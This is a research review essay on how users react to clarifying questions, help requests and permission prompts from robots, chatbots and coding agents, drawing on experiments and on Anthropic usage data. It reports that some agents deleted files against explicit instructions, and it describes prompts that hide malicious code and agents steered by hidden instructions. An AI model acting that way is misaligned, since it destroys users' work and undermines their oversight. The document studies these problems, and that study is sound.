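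The people who help robots are often strangers with nothing to gain. The programmer has a good reason to answer the agent's questions, since they lose something if it tidies the folder badly. But people who pay for an assistant may feel that the work is its job. Some players in the office game objected to the mail robot on similar grounds. One said it should ask the employees responsible for it, and another thought it should be smart enough to know the layout. It isn't obvious whether an assistant's users would be influenced more by their stake in the result or by the feeling that the work is the assistant's job, and none of these experiments compared how a robot's owner and a stranger respond to the same request.

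A reply to an assistant is also weaker evidence that the person didn't mind being asked, because the task is their own. A passer-by who resents a robot's request can keep walking, but a user who ignores a clarifying question leaves their own task unfinished, so even an irritated user will usually answer. In the virtual-reality experiment, nearly every spoken request succeeded even though two-thirds of the participants called speech rude.

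Typing "only the logs" takes less work than moving two chairs, which should make users more tolerant of an assistant's questions than of a robot's requests. Effort mattered to six people in the virtual-reality experiment, who said they were less willing to help when the robot needed a push. But short answers can take a lot of thought. To say whether the program still needs a source file, the programmer may have to open it and remember what it does. Most people also walked past the street robot, even though it needed only a few spoken words, but many may not have realised that it was asking for anything.

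Robots also tend to ask about different things than AI assistants do. The mail robot asked for directions, which it could in principle have got from a map, whereas often only the user can answer a clarifying question. People then have less reason to complain that the machine should already know, so they might accept clarifying questions more readily than help requests. This advantage disappears if the agent asks something it could have found out for itself, such as which files the program loads. The programmer has then been interrupted unnecessarily, much like the office worker who walks to the lift and finds somebody already there.

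Some robotics researchers study clarifying questions. KnowNo, for instance, has a robot ask when more than one action seems plausible. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trained simulated household robots with different limits on how many questions they could ask without a penalty. Robots with higher limits succeeded more often but also asked more questions than they needed. The paper assumes that some users want few questions and others don't mind many. It does not measure how common each kind of user is or how their patience changes with use.

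Users are probably less willing to answer assistants than to help robots, because assistants ask more often. A pedestrian might meet a stuck delivery robot once a month, while someone who works with a coding agent may get several questions in a morning. Four of the 24 people in the virtual-reality experiment said that if they often met a robot that asked aloud for help, they might not help it. Similarly, people who tried several language-model coaches in *Substance over Style* (2025) ranked the one that mainly asked questions last. But some players in the office game received 20 robot requests within about half an hour, which is more than most chatbot users get, and frequency made no significant difference when players had time to spare. The game was far too short to detect irritation that builds up over weeks.

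Robots may also get help because people feel sorry for them. Nine people in the virtual-reality experiment said the sad face made them want to help, and one player in the office game felt bad for the mail robot. A text box probably gets less sympathy, but a physical body isn't essential, since the mail robot was only a small figure in a two-dimensional game. Even so, an assistant would gain little by pleading. Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch found that the sad face reduced people's trust in the robot's abilities, and four people said it made them uncomfortable.

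### Which findings carry over

The effect of users being busy is the most likely to carry over to language models. It appeared both in people's behavior in the office game and in their survey answers, and it doesn't depend on the robot having a body or being stuck. People are likely to react worse to a language model's question when they are doing another job than when they are already reading the conversation. The benefit of asking selectively probably carries over too, because the simulated household agent already ran on a language model. The survey result on wasted trips suggests that users will resent questions whose answers the assistant could have looked up, but this evidence is weaker because respondents were only imagining the situation.

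The rates at which people helped robots don't carry over to language models. They ranged from 29% in the office game to 97% in virtual reality, mainly because the two groups had very different amounts of spare time, and a user with an unfinished task has an entirely different reason to answer. VADER's comparison doesn't carry over either. Even if a much larger experiment confirmed that people respect a robot that asks as much as one that gives up, it would not show how they compare a question with a confident answer. The advantage of games over speech seems to apply mainly to physical work, because it was significant only when the robot needed a push.

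These studies have not yet tested the comparison that matters most for language models, between asking a question and making a plausible guess that is sometimes wrong. An experiment could give people two agents to tidy copies of their own folders, one that asks first and one that guesses and is right 80% of the time. Half of the participants would learn about any mistakes immediately, and the other half would learn a week later. Everyone would rate both agents before and after finding out. If people preferred the guessing agent only until they discovered its mistakes, the problem would be when companies collect ratings. If they still preferred it afterwards, they would be willing to accept some damage in return for fewer questions.

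## What users do when a language model asks before answering

Researchers have compared people who answer a language model's clarifying questions with people who get a reply straight away. In most of these experiments, people liked being asked, or at least didn't object. The clearest drawback was that people who had answered questions checked the result less carefully.

### Two questions or none

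In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people each use an AI assistant in three everyday scenarios, such as choosing a flat, buying earbuds or arranging dinner with friends. Half got the assistant's recommendation directly, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

Each scenario had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the scenario left open. In one part, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week but could install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preference in two of the three parts. Each time, it offered two options, neither of them wrong, and gave an advantage and a disadvantage of each.

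Zheng and colleagues prepared the recommendations in advance and planted mistakes in some of them. Each participant saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke one. The assistant always followed the preferences participants had just given it. For instance, someone who chose to fit the lock themselves might be recommended one that suited this choice but took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements on the screen. They could then accept the recommendation or say which parts they wanted changed.

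All the differences in this table were statistically significant:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reading each recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

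People who answered questions also felt that the assistant understood their needs better (5.4 against 4.9 out of 7). They mostly disagreed that answering took extra effort, rating it 2.8 out of 7. The gain in satisfaction was modest, about a quarter of the typical spread in people's ratings. People rated their satisfaction before Zheng and colleagues told anyone about the mistakes, so the gain doesn't show how satisfied they would have been once they knew.

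Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, but 81% of the people who answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final recommendation more. Both results could be true, because people may trust one recommendation more without trusting the assistant more in general.

The questions may not have taken extra time overall. People who answered them spent about 26 seconds less reading each recommendation and 21 seconds less deciding what to do with it. These figures exclude the time spent answering, so the exchange saved time if people answered both questions in less than about 46 seconds, though part of that saving came from checking less.

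Questions raised acceptance by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and 13 for faulty ones, without making people noticeably worse at telling them apart. Some of the increase was reasonable, because without questions the assistant picked between the two options at random, and its choice often didn't suit the person. After questions, people asked for changes because of personal preference in 11% of cases instead of 19%.

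Whether questions help users depends on how many mistakes they prevent, but Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept the number of mistakes the same in both groups. At the acceptance rates they measured, an assistant that asks questions would have to make a quarter fewer mistakes for users to accept the same number. For example, if 12 answers in 100 are faulty without questions and 9 are faulty with them, users accept about 4.7 faulty answers in either case. Good questions could easily prevent that many mistakes about what the user wants, but they wouldn't stop the assistant from overlooking a delivery date.

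The acceptance rates might differ in ordinary use. Nobody in the experiment faced the consequences of a lock arriving late, and two-thirds of the recommendations contained a mistake. The mistakes were also fairly easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a statement that contradicted the assistant's sources.

### Why people checked less

People who were asked questions accepted more flawed recommendations, mostly when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those recommendations unchanged, compared with 43% when the mistake was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about and 39% among people who got no questions. People were also less likely to point out the mistake if the assistant had asked about that part (23% against 37%).

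Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. One comes from research on how people in conversation use questions, answers and acknowledgements to establish that they understand each other well enough to continue, a process linguists and psychologists call grounding. Someone who has said they want to fit the lock themselves, and has seen the recommendation reflect this, may feel that the installation is settled. They then have less reason to check the delivery date, even though their answer had nothing to do with delivery.

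The other explanation is personalisation. Users skim the paragraph about installation because it matches a choice they have just made, so it looks like a careful response to their needs. They may read the paragraph on the topic the assistant didn't ask about more closely, because it follows a random option and fits them less well.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every answer changed the recommendation. Zheng and colleagues think personalisation largely explains where people accepted mistakes, while grounding explains why they felt less need to double-check the recommendation as a whole. They also consider a simpler possibility, that people read faster because the questions had made them familiar with the options. But familiarity alone would not obviously make people feel less need to check.

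A further experiment could give some people recommendations based on preferences they had stated in a survey days earlier, without asking any questions in the conversation. If they checked just as little, personalisation would be the better explanation.

Either way, the programmer with the old files should be careful after answering a question. If the agent asks whether "old" covers the logs, a programmer who says yes may check less closely which logs it proposes to delete. Even people who see a problem don't always act on it. In 24% of the cases where participants later said they had noticed the planted mistake, they had left the paragraph containing it unchanged.

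### When people bring their own requests

Zheng and colleagues gave people scenarios to work through, but other researchers have used requests that mattered more to the participants. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) invited people to request any short document they liked. One wanted to repair a friendship after a 20-year silence, and another wanted a letter divorcing their cat. A program asked three questions about each request, all of which the person had to answer before continuing. It then showed two documents side by side, one based on the request and the answers and the other on the request alone.

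People preferred the document that used their answers in 41 of 71 cases, preferred the other document in 25, and had no preference in five. When Tix asked people about answering questions, 59% disagreed that it was annoying after they had already explained what they wanted, and 84% said they would be willing to do it if this led to better results.

The advantage of the question-based documents is statistically significant only on a test that assumes in advance that questions can't make a document worse. Tix's program told the language model to add "creative original insights" only when it wrote the question-based document, so some of the preference may come from that instruction rather than from the users' answers.

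In 36 of the 71 cases, people then asked for changes to one or both documents. Afterwards, they were almost evenly split on which document was more useful (13 for the question-based one, 12 for the other and 11 for neither). Before any changes, the figures for all 71 cases were 40, 22 and 9. The number of cases is small, and the people who asked for changes may have been unusual, but the result suggests that correcting a first draft can sometimes replace answering questions beforehand. Correcting mistakes afterwards is practical for a letter, but less so when an assistant has deleted files.

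Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had people discuss their own health concerns with chatbots. In a first study with ten people, eight preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before giving any answer over one that answered at once and asked questions afterwards. One participant compared the chatbot that asked first to talking to a doctor, and said it inspired more confidence because it asked for more information before answering.

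In the largest of their studies, 130 people tried both a chatbot designed to ask questions and Google's ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The questioning chatbot asked a clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for Gemini. People found the questioning chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but when asked which they would prefer for a future topic, they favored neither overall.

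The questioning chatbot also had a different layout, which kept its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. People could read an answer while deciding whether to give more details. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effects of the questions from those of the layout. The comparison provides little evidence of how people would have reacted to a chatbot that gave no answer until they replied.

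The strongest preference for asking comes from a study whose participants did not have to answer the assistant's questions themselves. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), Darji and Lutellier built a coding assistant that asks for clarification when a request seems vague. Ten students with programming experience then read 50 pairs of finished conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the assistant asked for clarification, a language model playing the user replied, and the assistant answered. In the other, an ordinary assistant answered the vague request immediately. The students judged the answer after clarification more precise in 82% of the pairs and more correct in 66%.

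These figures show that clarification can improve an answer, but not that programmers would tolerate it. The assistant took an average of 133 seconds to produce its questions, longer than the two minutes allowed in the earlier folder example for reading and answering one. The students never had to wait for the questions. The ordinary assistant was also a very small model, and in the paper's opening example it described a piece of code that the programmer wanted it to finish. A stronger model would often have guessed correctly, leaving less for a question to improve.

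The coding assistant's test for vague requests was right 73% of the time, so it would sometimes ask a programmer to clarify a request that was already clear. Darji and Lutellier call these unnecessary questions "low-cost", but they did not measure how programmers react to them.

### Good questions and bad ones

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues deliberately gave people bad questions as well as good ones. They had 89 people use a search engine for tasks such as planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington. Most participants saw a clarifying question with clickable answers in a box above the search results. They could click an answer, ignore the question or type a new search.

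A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with the city in Washington among the answers. A bad one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. People clicked an answer to 63% of the good questions but only 26% of the bad ones. The results below come from whole search sessions:

| Questions in the session | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Rated helpful | Rated unhelpful |
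|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 50% |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 72% | 12% |
| Only bad ones | 3.00 | 22% | 70% |

Sessions with only good questions lasted longer on average than those without questions (90 seconds against 67), but people also found more relevant pages (3.0 against 1.9). The differences in satisfaction are small compared with the variation between sessions, and Zou and colleagues don't report that they are statistically significant. The pattern is still plausible, and the helpfulness ratings are consistent with it.

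When the search engine showed a question at every search, whatever its quality, average satisfaction was between 3.17 and 3.32, no better than with no questions. Users dislike bad questions, but a company that looked only at that average might conclude that they dislike all questions, and remove the ones people found useful too.

Bad questions could also affect how people respond later in the session. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a bad question came before a good one, and 3.28 where the good one came first. Zou and colleagues say a good follow-up question can make up for a bad start, but the improvement was slight, since sessions with one bad question after another averaged 2.97.

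The time and thought that a question takes may be a poor guide to how much people mind it. In a pilot for the document experiment, the program sometimes asked for simple details such as the user's name or organisation. People saw little value in this, since they could easily fill in those details themselves. They valued questions that made them think or gave them a new idea about their request, according to Tix's (2024) dissertation on the pilot and the main experiment, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*. In the main experiment, 74% said that the questions had made them consider their request in new ways.

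Several of these experiments probably used better questions than a typical product does. Zheng and colleagues had a language model write 54 questions and kept the 18 that two researchers rated highest. Participants rated the usefulness of those questions at nearly 8 out of 10. Zou and colleagues wrote their questions by hand and discarded any question if experts and ordinary users disagreed about its quality.

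In contrast, trained annotators in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) rated only 6.4% of the questions that Microsoft's Bing generated automatically as good, 86.5% as fair and 7.1% as bad. The standard was demanding, because a question that missed a single meaning could not be rated good, and current language models can probably write better questions. Even so, people probably react more favourably to carefully selected questions than to whatever an assistant happens to ask.

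### Asking again when people hesitate

Users usually already know the answer to a clarifying question. Sometimes, though, they haven't made up their minds, and pressing them for an answer may do harm. The evidence comes from a randomised trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking to an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

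To find out why, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) analysed all 17,930 messages from the conversations. The form presented each decision once and accepted any reply, whereas the agent asked each person to settle on something about ten times on average and almost always asked again when they didn't choose. In one exchange, the agent asked whether it would be better to seek advice or apply widely to find a better-paid job. The person said a combination. The agent then asked which they would realistically try first, and the person guessed that they would seek advice, maybe the following week.

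Just over half of the repeated requests led to a commitment. People expressed these commitments less firmly than other commitments, at 3.8 compared with about 4.3 on a five-point scale of certainty. People who received the most demands to decide also reported the most doubt at the end. After accounting for initial doubt, age and gender, a one-standard-deviation increase in demands was associated with an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in doubt.

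The trial randomly assigned people to the agent or the form, but not to different numbers of demands. Indecisive people hesitate more, so the agent asks them again, and they might have ended up doubtful anyway. Nepal and colleagues tested 32 possible links between the agent's behaviour and people's final state, and only this one remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In the smaller study, the link was weaker and not significant. The researchers call the pressure to decide a candidate explanation rather than a proven cause.

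These demands were meant to make people commit to a plan, whereas most clarifying questions are meant to get information the agent needs. But users of ordinary assistants are also often undecided. The programmer may never have thought about what "old" means. If they answer "I'm not sure" and the agent asks again, they may pick an option just to move on, and the agent will then follow an instruction they don't really mean. Nepal and colleagues recommend asking for a decision once and accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer.

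### When people can ignore the question or leave

People in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Tix had to answer the questions to continue. Zamani and colleagues analysed 74.6 million occasions on which Bing displayed a clarifying question, with clickable answers, above its ordinary search results. Bing's users could scroll past the question without answering.

Vague questions that would suit almost any search, such as "What would you like to know about…?", were common but drew relatively few clicks. More specific questions, such as "Who are you shopping for?", drew far more. Click rates differed by as much as 500% between types of question. People who typed a full question into the search box were also more likely to use Bing's question than people who typed only keywords. That is encouraging for chatbots, whose users normally write in sentences.

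People were only about half as likely to click on a clarifying question when their search term had several separate meanings as when it had one meaning with several aspects. This is surprising, because a question seems most likely to help when the term is ambiguous. Zamani and colleagues suggest that the top results often matched the most common meaning, so most people already had what they wanted. If so, people skip a question when a good guess at the answer appears beside it. A chatbot that asks a question and waits for a reply doesn't give them a guess to use instead.

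Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in searches where people used the questions than in Bing searches overall. Zamani and colleagues counted someone as dissatisfied if they quickly returned from a result or soon typed a similar search. The comparison doesn't show that the questions helped, because people chose whether to use them and Bing did not display one for every search. Zamani and colleagues published click rates only relative to the average, so readers can't tell how many people ignored the questions.

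In two studies by Sayres and colleagues, whether people answered a chatbot's questions seemed to depend more on where the questions appeared than on people's patience. In the first study, one chatbot asked only questions at first, and all ten people answered. In the second, the chatbot gave long answers with clarifying questions in the middle or at the end, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, others thought they were optional, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about privately.

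People who leave provide stronger evidence of impatience, but researchers rarely study them. Tix recruited participants through social media advertisements, so they could close the page as easily as any other website. They entered 89 requests and abandoned 14. Tix discarded these cases and did not report how many people left at the questions. If all 14 were different people who left because the questions annoyed them, the share who weren't annoyed would fall from 59% to just under half. Some would probably have left anyway, but knowing how many would require a version that asked no questions.

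### Paid participants and ordinary customers

These studies are evidence against the simple claim that people dislike being asked questions. People were slightly more satisfied after two relevant questions, most of Tix's participants were not annoyed by three, and most people in the first health study preferred to answer several before getting any advice. None of these experiments found that people clearly preferred an assistant that didn't ask, as at least one should have if impatience were strong and general.

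But paid participants have less reason to be impatient than customers do. Zheng and colleagues paid people £3 for a session that typically lasted 17 minutes, and participants in the 130-person health study had to spend at least three minutes with each chatbot. A question takes up time that these people had already agreed to give, but it delays a customer who is trying to finish a report before a meeting. In the office game with the mail robot, being busy greatly reduced people's willingness to help. None of the language-model experiments varied how busy people were, which may be the condition that matters most.

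The tasks were also short. Participants in *Is That Clear?* answered six questions in less than half an hour, at the start of tasks they were already concentrating on. The experiment can't show whether people would react differently to the sixth question of the morning, or to one that stops an agent in the middle of a long job while they are doing something else. It also can't show whether attitudes would improve with experience, if people learn that an assistant's questions save them from mistakes.

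Average ratings can hide a minority of users who matter commercially. Although 59% of Tix's respondents said the questions weren't annoying, the other 41% either said they were or were neutral. If an assistant's questions made most customers slightly more satisfied but led one in twenty to switch to a competitor, the average rating would rise while the company lost business. None of these studies measured whether people cancelled a subscription, switched products or came back the following week. The closest was the health study, which asked about future use, and the answers favoured neither chatbot.

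The studies therefore give good reason to expect that people with time to spare will accept a few relevant questions before a short task. They can't show how many busy customers would leave, or how quickly irritation builds up. A company could find out by randomly giving some customers an assistant that asks when unsure and others one that guesses, then comparing how many in each group still use it several months later. It would also need to check the finished work for mistakes, because Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that customers can be more satisfied with an assistant that asks even while accepting more of its mistakes.

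## How people respond to agents that stop during long tasks

Most of the language-model experiments ended within an hour, but people use coding agents for much longer. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 put average use of its coding agent, Claude Code, at 20 hours a week. Over that time, users get used to the agent's stops, change its settings or give up on it, and the company's records capture some of this. These records are better evidence of what people do than a short experiment, but worse evidence of why, because nobody randomly assigned users to an agent that asks or one that doesn't.

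### How often Claude Code stops, and for what

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers timed each turn from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, when the user is probably still watching. But by early January, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, while in late September that threshold was under 25 minutes. If such a long turn ends with a question, the user may well have moved on to other work.

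The researchers also sorted 500,000 sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code asks questions more often than people interrupt it. Questions and interruptions both became more common on harder tasks, but questions increased faster.

Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but harder tasks probably have more steps, so an agent that asked at random moments might show a similar pattern. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the figures.

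These were the most common reasons for stopping. The right-hand column fits them to the kinds of message described earlier, which Anthropic did not use:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Closest kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Clarifying question |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Help request |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Clarifying question |
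| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | Help request |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission prompt |

Claude sorted the stops into categories, and the list is incomplete. If we take the list at face value, about half of the stops were clarifying questions and a third were requests for help. Users have little reason to resent being asked for a password, since the agent can't guess it. The 11% figure probably excludes most ordinary permission prompts, which the software shows during a turn.

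The request itself was vague in only 13% of the stops, as with the programmer's "clean up the old files". In the largest group, the user may have stated the goal clearly, but the agent had found more than one way to reach it. Someone who asks for a faster program may have no opinion on whether the agent should store earlier results or rewrite the slowest part. Their answer then helps little unless they know something the agent doesn't, such as that a colleague is about to replace the slow part.

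### What experienced users change

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

A user who turns on auto-approve has not rejected clarifying questions, because the agent can still ask, for example, what "old" means. The rise in auto-approve therefore does not necessarily show that users are growing impatient with being asked.

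The figures don't prove that people grew tired of permission prompts either. Manual approval is the default, and as Anthropic points out, some users may take time to set the product up as they like it. They may also have learned that the agent's actions are usually safe.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had started about five a day. People who found the agent annoying or unreliable had probably left by then, so some of the increase could come from their leaving rather than from anyone changing their habits. Even these heavy users left full auto-approve off in roughly half or more of their sessions.

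Interruptions can't measure how much users dislike questions, because an agent has already stopped when it asks one. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, a well-timed question would presumably have got the same information sooner. Another 17% of interruptions came from users who were impatient with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. The remaining common reasons were that users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

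Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently. New users approve each action and can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also mentions a simpler explanation that fits the figures: experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The agent ran without interruption in about 91% of experienced users' turns, but nobody can tell from that rate alone how many of those users were watching.

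The company saw less human involvement in complex work among its business customers too. It estimated that a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may stop doing it on the tasks where an agent has the most to ask about.

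People may also intervene less because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### When many agents wait for one person

The robot experiments suggested that being busy affects how people take a request more than almost anything else does. Someone who gets a request from one agent while running several is busy partly because of the others. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and they describe human attention as the bottleneck for the agents' output.

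The most striking figure from their study is 80%, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) defines it in two ways in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The body of the article gives it as the share of elapsed time in Claude sessions that agents spent waiting for human input, while the summary line gives it as the share of session delays that this waiting accounted for. In an hour-long session with ten minutes of delays, the agent would have waited 48 minutes on the first reading and 8 on the second.

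The first reading is more likely to be right. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, also describes the 80% as the share of an interactive session that the agent spends waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, writes that the agents spend more time waiting than working, which follows only from the first reading.

Even so, the 80% doesn't measure how much is lost when agents ask questions, because an agent that has finished its work also waits for a person to give the next instruction. Idle agents may not matter much, either. Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business.

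The same 80% could come from very different working days. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of a person's attention. With perfect timing, one person can keep six such agents going, because five work while the sixth gets its answer. With 25 agents, a full round of answers takes 50 minutes, so each agent works for 10 minutes and is idle for 40. Now suppose a person with just one agent goes to a meeting and replies 40 minutes after it stops. That agent is also idle 80% of the time. The person with 25 agents does nothing but answer questions and would probably love to have fewer, while the person in the meeting may not even notice the question until afterwards.

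Unnecessary questions do more harm when other agents are waiting. If ten agents are in the queue, a needless two-minute question delays each of them by two minutes, or 20 minutes in total. Whether that delay matters depends on how soon the person needs the results, but a question that would be worth answering if only one agent were running may not be worth answering while ten others wait.

Some Anthropic employees found the requests tiring. One supplied the phrase "army of Claudes" in the title of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article. Another, whom Hochstein quotes, compared the agents to children who sound as urgent about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. This engineer complained less about the number of requests than about having no way to tell which ones mattered. Hochstein connects the complaint to an old requirement in research on human-machine teams that a machine should keep track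 of what the people around it are doing before it interrupts them.

Employees responded by building more tools, such as an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein puts it at 29% in the infrastructure group. This work includes writing instructions and checking results as well as answering agents' questions.

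Agents also produce more text than many users can read. At 250 words a minute, reading one week of an employee's agent output would take 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than twice the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who answers an agent's question has therefore usually not read most of the work that led to it, and may have to rely on the agent's summary to understand the choice.

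Anthropic's staff are not typical customers. They build the product they were using, and one described constant pressure "to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything". Their experience is more useful as an early look at what happens when one person directs many agents than as a measure of how ordinary users feel about an occasional question.

### Permission prompts and fatigue

The evidence that users grow impatient is strongest for permission prompts, though even here researchers have described fatigue more often than they have measured it. Claude Code users can turn the prompts off or confine the agent to a restricted environment, which Anthropic says takes effort to set up and maintain. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced another option, an automated check that replaces most prompts.

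In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. About 70% came from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the rest from sources such as social media and product forums. In 158 reports the agent had done confirmed harm, and the others described possible attacks or weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues argue that approval fatigue also drives users to "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs unchecked.

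In the collection, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved losses that users could not fully recover. But the collection can't show how common approval fatigue is or how often prompts succeed, because people don't file a public report when they read a prompt, refuse it and keep their files.

Even when users aren't fatigued, asking them is of little use if the question leaves out what they need to know, as in the off-switch game with two versions of an operating system. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to run a routine command to build a program. If the user approves, hidden code in one of the program's components reads their private login key and changes their settings. The prompt shows only the harmless-looking command, so even a careful user would probably approve it.

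Clarifying questions would not have prevented many of these incidents either. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another was told to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. These users had already said what they wanted, so the agents needed to follow the instructions, or at least show the users a list to check before acting.

In the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew when the user became aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, 10% noticed later, and the rest didn't notice until security researchers reported it. This seems to count against the idea that users discover mistakes too late to blame the product. But people can only report damage they have found. A programmer who hasn't yet noticed that "old_results" is missing won't appear in the collection, so the true share of late discoveries is almost certainly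 higher.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, and then surveyed 115, about how they decide what to let an agent do. The practitioners' decisions depended on how risky and wide-ranging an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with actions that were destructive, involved sensitive data or went beyond the task. How closely they checked also depended on how important the task was and on time pressure.

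These accounts are self-reported, and someone who clicks "approve" without reading is unlikely to remember each occasion. Still, the accounts describe selective attention, not a general dislike of prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. If a programmer approves 20 deletions in a row but stops reading after the fifth, a tool that learns from their behaviour might treat the approvals as a preference not to be asked about deletions.

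Two earlier experiments that Salerno and colleagues cite give mixed evidence about stopping to ask. In one, by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of once at the end, so people can welcome extra stops in a long task when they come at sensible moments. In the other, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. When asked about those excessive actions, people explicitly approved most of them.

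*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined complaints and praise on a much larger scale, using 73,093 Reddit posts from early 2026 by people who had used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model labelled each post with the value at stake, such as autonomy or affordability, and whether the agent had met it. The agent had usually met that value when people wrote about what it had delivered, but mostly had not when they wrote about supervising it.

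Supervision frustrated many of these users, but they may have wanted opposite things. One person might complain that OpenClaw kept asking for permission and another that it spent their money without asking, and both would count as unhappy with supervision. The posts also come from people who chose to write about their experience, which leaves out most users who silently click "approve". Ma and colleagues found that values were unmet especially often in posts about exposure to risk (met in 10.7% of posts) and about the burden on users' money and other resources (34.7%). Fewer prompts would relieve some of those worries and make others worse.

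Fatigue also depends on how many prompts a product shows. Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, reports that in a mode where software reviews the agent's riskier actions, users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. People who see prompts that rarely may well read them. None of this evidence shows how many prompts a day it takes before users stop reading them.

### Whether a question returns the decision to the user

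Whether an agent that asks a question really leaves the decision to the user depends on how the user arrives at an answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) examines the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, is the full paper on this trial. The researchers recruited 50 professional analysts who specialise in inferring cause and effect from data. Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding the programme or ending it.

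*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices the analysts had to make along the way, each with two defensible options. The analysts could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. They could include all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. They also had to choose between two standard statistical methods for comparing farms.

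A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option.

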